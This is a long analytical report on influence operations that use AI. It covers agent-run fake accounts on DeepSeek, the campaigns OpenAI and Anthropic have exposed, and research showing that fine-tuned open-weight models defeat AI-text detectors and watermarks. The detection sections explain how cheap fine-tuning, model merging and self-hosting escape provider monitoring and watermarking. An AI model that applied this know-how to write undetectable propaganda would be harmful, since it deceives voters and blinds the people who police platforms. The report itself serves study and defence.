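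The account and follower numbers don't show whether agents on a Chinese model did the work either. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, and memes with wide appeal can attract followers without sophisticated software. But Meta reported only on its own platforms and may have withheld technical details, and the US officials may have known about accounts elsewhere. The follower count is reliable and the Iranian origin is well supported, but the claim about agents on a Chinese model depends on what officials told one newspaper.

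The Chinese state-backed campaign is even harder to assess. According to Al Bayan, US officials said that China had tested the same methods. The published summaries do not include the operation's name, target, number of accounts or specific model. A test would fit Ohlberg's finding that autonomous systems in China were mostly still being tested, but the available information is too limited to count this as a documented case.

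### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

IntelEye's campaign is the best documented of those run by agents because the company admitted most of the facts. Former employees of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. Its agents used DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts, which joined arguments about Israeli politics before the October 2026 election. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

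IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek told *The New York Times* that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been doing defensive research to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting it. The company bought about 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. According to Ynet, Sellek also said that the model itself chose the topics and wrote the texts, and that in hindsight IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment.

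Posting on both sides fits the research explanation, since a paying client would usually want one side to win. It fits equally well with a company testing a system it hoped to sell later, because the comments could take either side in a test. No client is publicly known. The people who argued with the accounts shortly before an election didn't know they were part of an experiment. If Sellek's explanation is true, IntelEye deceived voters without trying to sway them, which puts its activity just outside the definition of an influence operation.

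A Meta spokesperson said the accounts appeared to be part of a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them. Meta could remove them without knowing which model wrote the comments.

IntelEye's admission is good evidence that it used DeepSeek, but not that it hosted the model, because Sellek didn't say in the published remarks where it ran. Sellek's phrase about models with "insufficient safeguards" could mean that DeepSeek's ordinary version was permissive enough. In that case IntelEye could have used DeepSeek's API, and DeepSeek could have seen every prompt.

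The summaries describe agents that opened their own accounts, but IntelEye bought its accounts ready-made, and nine out of ten were useless. GoLaxy had the same difficulty with its supply of accounts. A shortage of working accounts limits how many comments an operator can post, even if a free model can write an unlimited number.

Sellek said the comments weren't very successful at raising engagement. But a modest model can run such accounts more easily than it can do most agent work, because its errors don't accumulate. An agent that posts a foolish comment can move on to the next one, and if a platform closes its account, the operator has lost one of a thousand accounts.

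### The second Israeli company

The other Israeli case shows how loosely people use "open-source". According to The Times of Israel, the newspaper was referring to a "commercial operation based in Israel" in Meta's August report, and didn't seem to have independent information about it. Ynet thought Meta was describing IntelEye. The Times of Israel is probably right, because IntelEye's accounts argued about Israeli politics, while the operation Meta described targeted eight other countries, including France, Australia, Togo and Gabon.

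Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to this operation, and judged that it probably worked for several clients. The operation set up pages that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, some of them attacked candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of the country. A second layer of automated accounts commented on the pages' posts to make them look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts, though some of those followers may have been the operation's own.

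According to Meta, the operators generated the comments through "one AI-platform's API", which probably means a company's paid service. If the reports of a Chinese open-weight model are also correct, the operators were probably sending their prompts to DeepSeek, Alibaba or a third-party host running the model. That company could have noticed thousands of requests for political comments in other people's voices and closed the account. Meta's report doesn't identify the platform, and there is no public evidence of whether it was monitoring its customers.

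### How common agent campaigns are

These cases don't show that operators in general have adopted agents. *More sophistication, less slop*, by the US contractor Two Six Technologies, examined pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found that the operators were not using AI to post more, but were probably using it to improve their posts. Agents are most useful for posting in volume, so this is some evidence against a large shift to them. However, the study covers only accounts that its software recognised, so it may have missed agents that behaved convincingly enough.

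Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told *The New York Times* that agent-led campaigns will probably become more common as the technology spreads. That seems likely, given how cheap the models are. But the use of a Chinese model won't show who is behind such a campaign. DeepSeek's weights are available to anyone, and the only agent campaign whose operator has confirmed using them was run by an Israeli company.

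## How many operators still use monitored chatbots, and why

Model providers have exposed more influence operations using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini than anyone has found using self-hosted models. Some operators fall into both groups. Dougan reportedly used Claude as well as his own server, and the Chinese police user who described locally run models used ChatGPT to edit those descriptions. The published cases are good evidence of what operators do with monitored chatbots, but they don't reliably show how many operators have stopped using them.

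### What the providers have counted

OpenAI first described influence operations in May 2024, when it reported five. By October of that year, it had disrupted more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" (OpenAI, 2024), and a year later it put the total since February 2024 at over 40 networks. The two later totals also include malware developers and romance scammers. Only two of the seven case studies published with the last total were influence operations.

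Counting the cases one by one is more useful. Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI described at least 11 influence operations.

| Operation, date of report | Apparent origin | Main work done in ChatGPT | Material from elsewhere | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", October 2025 | Russia | Articles, video scripts, translation into French | Videos | 2 |
| "Nine-emdash Line", October 2025 | China | Posts in English and Cantonese | A video attacking the Philippine president | 2 |
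| "Trolling Stone", February 2026 | Russian speakers, a user in Pakistan | Articles, translation, comments | None reported | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", February 2026 | Russia | Long articles and posts | At least one image, apparently from Gemini | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", February 2026 | Russia | Posts and batches of comments | Other posts on the same accounts | High 3 |
| Police "cyber special operations", February 2026 | China | Status reports | All the posts that OpenAI found | Not rated |
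| "Data Center Bandwagon", June 2026 | China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | None reported | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | China | Comments and cartoons | False stories about stolen ChatGPT data | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Promotional posts | The website's articles | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Russia | Reports to superiors | Most of a fake think tank's research | 5 |
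| "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 | Iran | Revising and pitching articles, comments | None reported | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

In nine of the 11 cases, the operators used ChatGPT mostly for material they meant to publish, and in the other two mostly for internal reports. Three cases contain clear signs of a second AI model, but the true number may be higher because OpenAI can't see what its customers do with other companies' tools. Only the police case involves a claim of self-hosting.

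Cases also vary widely in size. The police case involved one ChatGPT account, whose user described hundreds of colleagues. In OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), five accounts covered two separate operations. CNA noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it banned in October 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted nine influence operations since the previous December. According to WDBO, they came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. China isn't on that list, although it accounts for four of OpenAI's 11 cases, so one provider's cases are a poor guide to another's. Chinese operators may prefer ChatGPT, or OpenAI may be better at finding them.

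Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, it described them as examples of the most notable misuse rather than "typical misuse". The year before, Anthropic (2025) had described an operator who used Claude to direct over a hundred fake accounts for paying clients. OpenAI linked that operator to one it had itself banned, under the name "A2Z", so adding the two companies' totals would count some operators twice.

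Google's findings are the least useful for counting operators. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on AI misuse every few months, but mostly covers hacking. Tom's Hardware quoted Google as saying that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia had used Gemini to make political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google hadn't seen any of this material in use, so these cases can't be counted as four campaigns.

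In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt argues that AI companies should report threats routinely, as social media companies have done over the past decade, to create a public record of foreign influence activity and give other investigators leads. Regular reports with fixed definitions would also let researchers compare one year with the next, which nobody can do properly now.

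### Why the counts don't give a migration rate

Providers see only their own customers, so an operator who moves entirely to a model on a private machine disappears from their records, just like one who gives up. Outside researchers can find a campaign regardless of which model wrote it, but they usually can't tell which model was used unless the operator leaks a prompt or admits it.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, counts incidents of foreign manipulation in its annual reports. These counts avoid the providers' bias because they start from publicly visible material. But an analyst who finds a fake article usually can't tell whether it was written with ChatGPT, a model on a third-party host or a model on a laptop, so even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how many operators had moved away from monitored chatbots.

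The known cases could greatly understate how many operators self-host. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 operators use monitored models and 50 self-host. Providers expose 40% of the first group, and outsiders identify the model used by 4% of the second. That gives 20 known cases involving monitored models and two involving self-hosted ones. Self-hosting would seem to account for 9% of operators when the true share is 50%.

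Now suppose that 20 operators leave the monitored models over the next year, and the providers' detection rate improves to 80%. The providers will expose 24 of the 30 who remain, up from 20, even though the number of operators using their models has fallen by two fifths. So the list of ChatGPT cases can grow while many operators leave ChatGPT, and it could shrink simply because there are fewer investigators.

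To measure migration, researchers would need to find a set of campaigns without knowing which models they used, then identify the model behind each one. Social networks can find such campaigns because they detect fake accounts by their behaviour, but they rarely identify the model. Even Meta, which exposed the Israeli operation with 1,044 Instagram accounts, publicly described the operation's model only as one AI platform's API.

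### "Dark Clark" and reports to superiors

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation with a wider reach than any other it had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT to write relatively little of what the public saw. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", an invented person through whom the operators seemed to control their fake think tank, the Social Research Center. According to Business Today, the think tank claimed an interest in the Indian diaspora in Latin America.

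The think tank's unwitting local employees produced most of its original material, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used AI mainly for internal reports, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. They also used it for fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which appeared online.

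The operation earned its Category 5 rating for a stunt in Peru. According to the operators' own reports, they impersonated a regional education authority and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. The US broadcaster NPR reported that Polish media picked up the story and that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

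This success depended on impersonating an official body and on an old quarrel between Poland and Ukraine. A small model on a private machine could probably have written a letter to a school, as well as the internal reports, which only needed to satisfy a manager. The operators therefore had little obvious need for one of the best models available, and must have chosen ChatGPT for some other reason.

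### "Bogus Bylines" and articles that editors accepted

The Iranian operation behind the seven invented journalists depended much more on good writing. Its operators used ChatGPT to revise the articles and to draft the emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI named the operation "Bogus Bylines" and thought it looked like the work of a commercial company acting for a client, but couldn't identify the company.

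The nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or roughly six a month. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 by four of the fake authors. Others appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US site. Anyone can post there without review, so those placements don't show that an editor was fooled.

Darren Linvill told NPR that AI helped the operators write text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this harder a few years ago. That seems right, but Linvill was comparing ChatGPT with having no such tool. A good open-weight model might have got the same articles accepted, but nobody has tested that.

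The operators also generated batches of comments about the US–Iran war in English and Persian. These drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many from the operation's own accounts. The same provider's models produced both the articles and the comments, so the difference in reach probably came mostly from the outlets' existing readers.

At six articles a month, the operators had little to gain from saving a few cents on each. An editor who spots one clumsy article may reject everything that author submits later, so the operators had reason to pay for the best writing they could get. For this kind of work, a monitored model may be worth the risk of a ban.

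### "Data Center Bandwagon" and a contractor's daily work

The Chinese group that wrote about electricity bills seems to have been a social media team at a private technology company, working for provincial governments. OpenAI called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators used ChatGPT for almost all their desk work. Besides the comments, comic strips and work reports, they asked it for code to log in to several social networks and manage interactions there. They also had it caption stock pictures of the electricity market, remove links from text and put lists of usernames into spreadsheets. Their report on Facebook personas also discussed paid advertising.

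They also wrote for Chinese people living abroad. Posing as immigrants, students and mothers in the United States, they wrote messages urging a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to criticise American policy. When they asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", it refused to write personal attacks. They kept using ChatGPT for their other work.

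Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI placed the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, along with "Tech and Tariffs", a separate Chinese campaign that criticised US trade policy. One user in the second group called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. The group asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

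Access and ability alone don't easily explain why these two campaigns used ChatGPT. Their operators had to use VPNs to reach it from China, where DeepSeek and Qwen are freely available and no provider has much reason to expose a campaign for a provincial government. Local models are also at the smallest disadvantage when writing short comments. OpenAI found it ironic that the campaigns had used American AI to write about American AI, and wrote that it couldn't determine why they had done so.

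### The International Burke Institute

The Russian users who promoted the International Burke Institute also used ChatGPT for only one part of the work. Besides the promotional posts, OpenAI found replies to real writers on the newsletter site Substack. One user wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels and regularly asked for Russian summaries of the channels.

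Alongside the copied articles, the institute's website had some that seem to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", a mistranslation of the three-party "traffic-light coalition". The operators had several ChatGPT accounts and could have used one to fix the error in seconds. They evidently cared much more about natural English in the promotional posts than in the articles the posts linked to.

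The website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Fortune (2026) found that another listed author didn't know the site was using her name, and that two listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute said it was a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the users in Russia. The posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

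### Why operators might stay

No operator in these cases is known to have explained why they used a monitored model. The evidence for their motives is what they asked the model for, what they did after a ban, and how investigators interpreted those actions.

| Explanation | Direct evidence | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing and translation | Operators asked for both | That a local model would have been noticeably worse |
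| Convenience | One account did many kinds of work | That this outweighed the risk of a ban |
| Staff taking shortcuts | Employees handed over reports and routine chores | That their managers hadn't approved it |
| Cheap replacement accounts | Banned operators came back | What the new accounts cost |
| Weak fear of exposure | Operators described their work openly | What they thought the provider could see |
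| Contractors paid by volume | Several were contractors, and one operation had posting quotas | How clients paid them |
| Lack of technical skill | Almost none | Nearly all of it |

Help with language is the best-documented reason operators use any chatbot. The first five operations that OpenAI exposed used its models to produce more text with fewer errors, and later ones asked for Argentinian Spanish, Cantonese and French. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reported that OpenAI thought AI made the two October 2026 operations more efficient and more fluent, but that their methods mostly predated generative AI. An open-weight model could provide much of the same help, so this is weaker evidence for why operators chose ChatGPT in particular. The evidence is strongest for "Bogus Bylines", where editors had to accept the writing.

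More of the cases are consistent with operators using monitored chatbots for convenience. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team would have needed at least a language model and an image generator to do the same work locally. The Chinese operation "Nine-emdash Line" used ChatGPT to look for niche forums and lists of common Tibetan names, and got much the same results as a search engine would have given. OpenAI concluded that using ChatGPT this way gave the operators more convenience but "not necessarily a greater capability". OpenAI was judging its own product, but a company is unlikely to play down what its model can do without some reason.

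Shortcuts by individual employees would explain why an organisation that can run local models still appears in OpenAI's reports. The police user treated ChatGPT "like a diary", according to Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*. In other cases linked to Chinese government bodies, OpenAI thought it was seeing use by individuals rather than official adoption. Another group used ChatGPT to write internal performance reviews of its campaign, according to Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries*. People in ordinary offices also paste work into chatbots that their employer hasn't approved. This explanation is still a guess, because the operators' employers may have known and not minded.

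Bans don't deter every operator, and several returned to monitored chatbots after one. "Stop News" was back within a year of its exposure, and the two Iranian operations from 2024 were generating tweets and articles again by early 2025. New accounts may be cheap, but the providers' reports don't give a price. Operators may also return because the alternatives are worse.

The main argument that operators don't fear exposure is how candid they are with ChatGPT. The "No Bell" user wrote an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and told ChatGPT it was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Users in other cases were careful mostly about what readers and social networks would notice. They had ChatGPT leave out em dashes and signs of a Russian author, and the "Trolling Stone" users asked for posts that would comply with Meta's rules. They also used VPNs, but operators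 in Russia and China need one to reach ChatGPT.

These operators may not have realised that OpenAI could read their chats, or they may have known and expected mild consequences. That expectation would have been fairly reasonable. The Burke Institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI exposed it, according to Brandt, and part of the "Nine-emdash Line" network on X carried on after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. Users who never say anything incriminating are also harder to catch, so the known cases probably make operators in general look more careless than they are.

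Contractors ran or seem to have run at least three of the 11 operations: "Stop News", "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Bogus Bylines". Payment by volume would give them little reason to worry about quality or a client's reputation. In "Trolling Stone", instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day, and required daily progress updates. The "Bogus Bylines" operators used a misleading calculation that overstated their social media results, which makes sense if a client was reading. But no contract or pay rate is public for any of these cases. Payment by volume also doesn't favour monitored models, since a local model can produce any number of posts and the cost per post is already small. At most, it explains why contractors don't spend time on a safer arrangement.

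Lack of technical skill is the explanation with the least support. It may hold for small operators, but it can't be the general explanation. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users asked ChatGPT for code, which suggests that they weren't strong programmers. But someone who can get a chatbot to automate logins on several social networks can also ask it how to install a local model. Dougan had the skill and the server to run a local model, and apparently still turned to Claude.

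Operators also stay partly because monitored models often do what they ask. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight providers would help with a state's information operations, using requests worded in four ways. Most of the models complied at least some of the time, so refusals are less of a reason to leave than they might seem. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often with requests based on accurate claims critical of China than with requests based on matched harmless claims. This would give an operator attacking Beijing a reason to avoid those models, but it wouldn't matter to a contractor for a Chinese province.

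### Several tools in one operation

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding customers who used more than one AI model. The clearest influence case was the returning "Stop News" operation, which made videos in stages:

1. The operators gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and had it write a video script.
2. They divided the script into pieces of two sentences.
3. They asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for a video generator for each piece.
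4. They had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French.
5. They apparently made the pictures with another company's model, which OpenAI couldn't identify.

A caption in one video contained a French spelling mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. A person or program had probably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack, and nobody who knew French had checked it. Each extra tool in the process could introduce errors.

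The "No Bell" user did something similar on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, this user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini and also had ChatGPT alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. The picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Gemini is also monitored, so using a second model doesn't necessarily mean avoiding supervision.

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* summed up the October 2025 cases as planning in ChatGPT and execution in other models, which describes the video work reasonably well but doesn't hold for all of the cases. "Stop News" also published articles that ChatGPT had written. In another case, Chinese hackers researched how to automate phishing emails with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that they did so. Of the 11 influence operations, the police case fits Axios' summary best, but even there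 ChatGPT refused to do the planning and mostly edited the reports afterwards.

Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that an operator's use of several models gives investigators "just a glimpse" of how it uses any one of them. Anyone trying to count the operators who have moved to local models has the same limited view. Most of the operations above had several jobs, and each could go to a monitored model, a local one, other software or a person. Describing an operator as moving from ChatGPT to a local model assumes that it has one model and one job for it.

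| Operation | Work in ChatGPT | Work done another way |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police | Editing reports | Posts, with local models according to the user |
| "Stop News" | Scripts, articles, translation | Videos, with another company's model |
| "Dark Clark" | Reports, some forged material | Research, by local staff |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Articles, by copying and machine translation |

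Part of what looks like migration is a division of labour. An operator might use a self-hosted model to write 10,000 comments of 30 words each, and ChatGPT to write 12 monthly reports of 1,000 words each. A list of operators would include this one as a ChatGPT user, and it would never appear to have left ChatGPT, even though 96% of its words came from the self-hosted model.

In the known cases, operators only partly divide their work by cost and risk. Dividing it purely that way would mean writing bulk comments locally, where a weaker model does nearly as well, and saving the monitored model for articles that have to get past an editor. "Bogus Bylines" fits this pattern in using ChatGPT for articles, but its operators also used it for comments. "Data Center Bandwagon" used the one company likely to expose it for the work that was easiest to move elsewhere, and for a report on evading detection.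 Many operators' choices probably depend more on which program an employee already has open than on cost or risk.

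## Detecting text from fine-tuned open-weight models

If an operator writes posts with a self-hosted model, no provider has a record that investigators could match to the posts. Investigators can still run the posts through an AI-text detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Detectors often work well on long text from an ordinary chatbot but badly on short posts from a model fine-tuned on real social media posts. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model this way costs less than a dollar.

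There are three main kinds of detection, and an operator with a private model can weaken all of them.

| Kind | What it looks for | What the defender needs | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Unusually predictable word choices | One or two other language models and a threshold | The model, its training and how freely it picks words |
| Trained classifier | Any difference between known human and machine texts | Many labelled examples | Whether the model resembles those in the examples |
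| Watermark | A hidden pattern in the word choices | A developer who put it there, and a secret key | Whether to use a watermarked model, and what further training to give it |

### Statistical tests and the Binoculars ratio

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to get the probability a model assigns to each of its tokens. These probabilities tend to be higher for machine-written text than for human writing.

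The usual measure is log-perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over all *L* tokens, of log P(token, given the tokens before it)

Less predictable text has a higher log-perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69, and if it gave every token a probability of one eighth, it would be 2.08.

Log-perplexity also depends on the subject of the text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) called this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was full of improbable word combinations, so a detector without the prompt would classify it as human writing.

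Binoculars corrects for this with a second quantity, cross-perplexity, which estimates how unpredictable a language model's own choices would be at the same points in the text. It compares the probabilities that two similar models assign to every token *v* in the vocabulary at every position *i*:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over all *i* and *v*, of P₁(*v* at *i*) × log P₂(*v* at *i*)

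Binoculars score = log-perplexity under model 1 / log cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2

A low score means the text is more predictable than its subject would suggest. Human writing scored about 1 on average, and Binoculars treats anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73. In Hans and colleagues' tests on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000.

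Binoculars also flags some famous human texts because models have memorised them. The US Constitution, for example, was flagged with a score of 0.76. In languages that were rare in its models' training data, such as Urdu, Binoculars raised few false alarms but missed much of the machine-written text. Such misses could be a problem with a network like CopyCop, which publishes in Swahili and Ukrainian.

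Binoculars can detect text that neither of its two models wrote. Hans and colleagues suggested that this works because most modern models have nearly the same design and were trained on much the same web pages. An operator can make a model less similar to the others by fine-tuning it. An operator who runs the model on a private machine also controls how often it picks less probable tokens, which directly affects the predictability that Binoculars measures. A threshold that suits a chatbot's normal settings may then be wrong.

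Short posts make detection harder because both quantities are averages. A 30-token post provides only 30 numbers to average, so one unusual name can shift the result.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier usually starts from an existing language model, often a small one called RoBERTa, and learns from thousands of texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. It can detect differences that no simple formula captures. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reported up to 99.6% accuracy, measured token by token, on text from 21 language models.

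Operators have far more than 21 models to choose from. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, at almost 200,000. That figure wouldn't include a model that an operator fine-tuned privately.

Classifiers often fail on models and subjects that were missing from their training examples. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that many classifiers relied on stylistic quirks of one collection of texts instead of stable signs of machine writing. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector with near-perfect scores got much worse when the subject or the model changed, and confidently labelled most human texts as machine-written. A social network that relied on such a detector could accuse more real people than bots.

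Statistical tests have the same problem. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of detector unreliable on unfamiliar models and after simple changes of style. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) compared nine detectors and found that the choice of model and the length of the text affected them more than any deliberate tampering did. False accusations were most common for short texts.

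Shill also found a flaw in how researchers usually test detectors against tampering. They alter the machine-written texts but not the human ones, so a detector can score well just by identifying the altered texts. When Shill altered the human texts too, some detectors misclassified all of them.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a developer puts into a model's word choices. In the best-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of tokens at each step, which might contain a quarter of the vocabulary. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking the next token. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. With a list of that size, about 25% of the tokens in human writing should be green, and the share in watermarked text is higher.

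Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. Suppose half the tokens in a watermarked text are green. A 200-token text would have 100 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance, a gap of about eight standard deviations. A 30-token post would have 15, compared with 7.5 expected by chance, and about one human post in 360 would have at least that many by luck.

A provider can add a watermark during sampling on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model runs the sampling software and can leave that step out. A watermark for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights, so that ordinary use of the model produces watermarked text. Developers can do this by training the model to imitate a watermarked one or by editing some of its weights directly.

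These watermarks survive compression well but further training much less reliably. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five versions on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues used a newer Llama in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026). *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) introduces a watermark that changes only the model's last layer.

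| Study | Further training | Watermarked texts detected before | Detected after | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 2,500 steps on general web text | 81–99% | 10–29% | 5% |
| Scharff and colleagues | On one domain, such as German or mathematics | About 98% | 15–25% in that domain, 28–40% outside it | 1% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | On instructions and answers | About 100% on news text | 100% on news text, 70% on answers to instructions | 1% |

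OpenStamp did much better than the older methods on news text, but all three studies found that a watermark fades fastest in the kind of writing used for fine-tuning. This makes propaganda harder to detect, because an operator would fine-tune on the same kind of political posts it plans to publish. Most of these tests also used passages of about 200 tokens, several times the length of a typical post.

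Merging models by averaging their weights also weakens watermarks. Scharff and colleagues simulated merges while training their watermark, which raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, they could still detect 84% of texts, compared with 73% when the watermark was trained on fewer tokens. The longer training would be expensive for a large model.

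Even a perfect watermark would not help detect text from models already released without one. A developer who uses OpenStamp has to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both versions could work out the difference. Bakshi and colleagues therefore noted that OpenStamp can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, which rules out Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Operators can use those models without having to remove a watermark.

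### An experiment with fine-tuned tweets

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of Canada's National Research Council tested detectors on text much closer to what an influence operation would publish. The Canadian defence department funded the study.

The researchers collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The tweets all predated March 2022, so few were likely to be machine-written. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four models wrote new tweets from the summaries: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two open-weight Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The models also paraphrased the human tweets and wrote variations on them. Altogether they produced 505,159 posts.

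The researchers also fine-tuned each model on either 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019 on random topics. With 2,000 tweets, this took under two hours and cost 30 cents for the larger Llama. For GPT-4o it cost $26 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They aimed only to make the models write like ordinary users and didn't tune them against any detector.

The strongest detector was a RoBERTa classifier trained separately for each model on that model's own posts. Four other detectors, including the commercial product GPTZero, were tested without adjustment. Humans wrote half the posts in each test, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares the original models with the versions fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

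| Model that wrote the posts | Trained classifier, accuracy | Trained classifier, machine posts caught at 1% false alarms | GPTZero, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 99.0% → 83.8% | 98.8% → 40.1% | 82.2% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 99.2% → 80.3% | 100% → 26.9% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% → 74.1% | 100% → 14.4% | 97.1% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% → 71.6% | 100% → 12.9% | 94.5% → 49.4% |

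Fine-tuning the language models reduced GPTZero's performance to chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four unadjusted detectors caught more than 5% of the fine-tuned models' posts.

The trained classifier is less useful than its accuracy suggests. It was 80% accurate on the larger Llama's posts, but it missed almost three quarters of them when the researchers held false alarms to 1%. A social network would need a limit like this because it can't accept many false accusations.

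Before fine-tuning, the models' tweets differed from human ones in obvious ways. GPT-4o's averaged 210 characters, compared with 140 for the human tweets, and had far too many emojis. Fine-tuning brought the average down to 150 characters and nearly eliminated the excess emojis. Profanity was about as common in the fine-tuned models' tweets as in human ones.

They were worse at mentions of other users and at links. The researchers removed both from all the tweets, assuming that a competent operator could add realistic ones separately. When the mentions and links were left in, the classifier's accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, so a careless operator would be somewhat easier to catch.

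After fine-tuning, the Llama posts were easier to detect than the GPT posts, so open weights don't themselves make text hard to detect. Open weights matter because no provider can monitor the fine-tuning.

### What human readers noticed

The researchers also recruited 250 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group tried to tell human tweets from those by the original GPT-4o, and the other did the same with the fine-tuned version. Every set included two obvious chatbot messages to catch anyone who wasn't reading carefully, and 94 people failed that check. The remaining 156 were right 61.2% of the time with the original model and 53.9% with the fine-tuned one, compared with about 50% for guessing.

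Participants expected machine-written tweets to be formal, grammatical and full of hashtags and emojis. These clues helped them spot the original model's tweets but misled them about the fine-tuned model's. Experts on influence operations might do better, but the study didn't test them. The result suggests that a social network can't rely on ordinary users to report machine-written posts.

The study used only English text, and all the human posts came from X. Dawkins and colleagues expected detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit, so the results apply more to a bot network's replies than to CopyCop's articles. The researchers also generated all the machine posts themselves, because collecting real ones would first require a reliable way to detect them.

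### Training detectors on fine-tuned output

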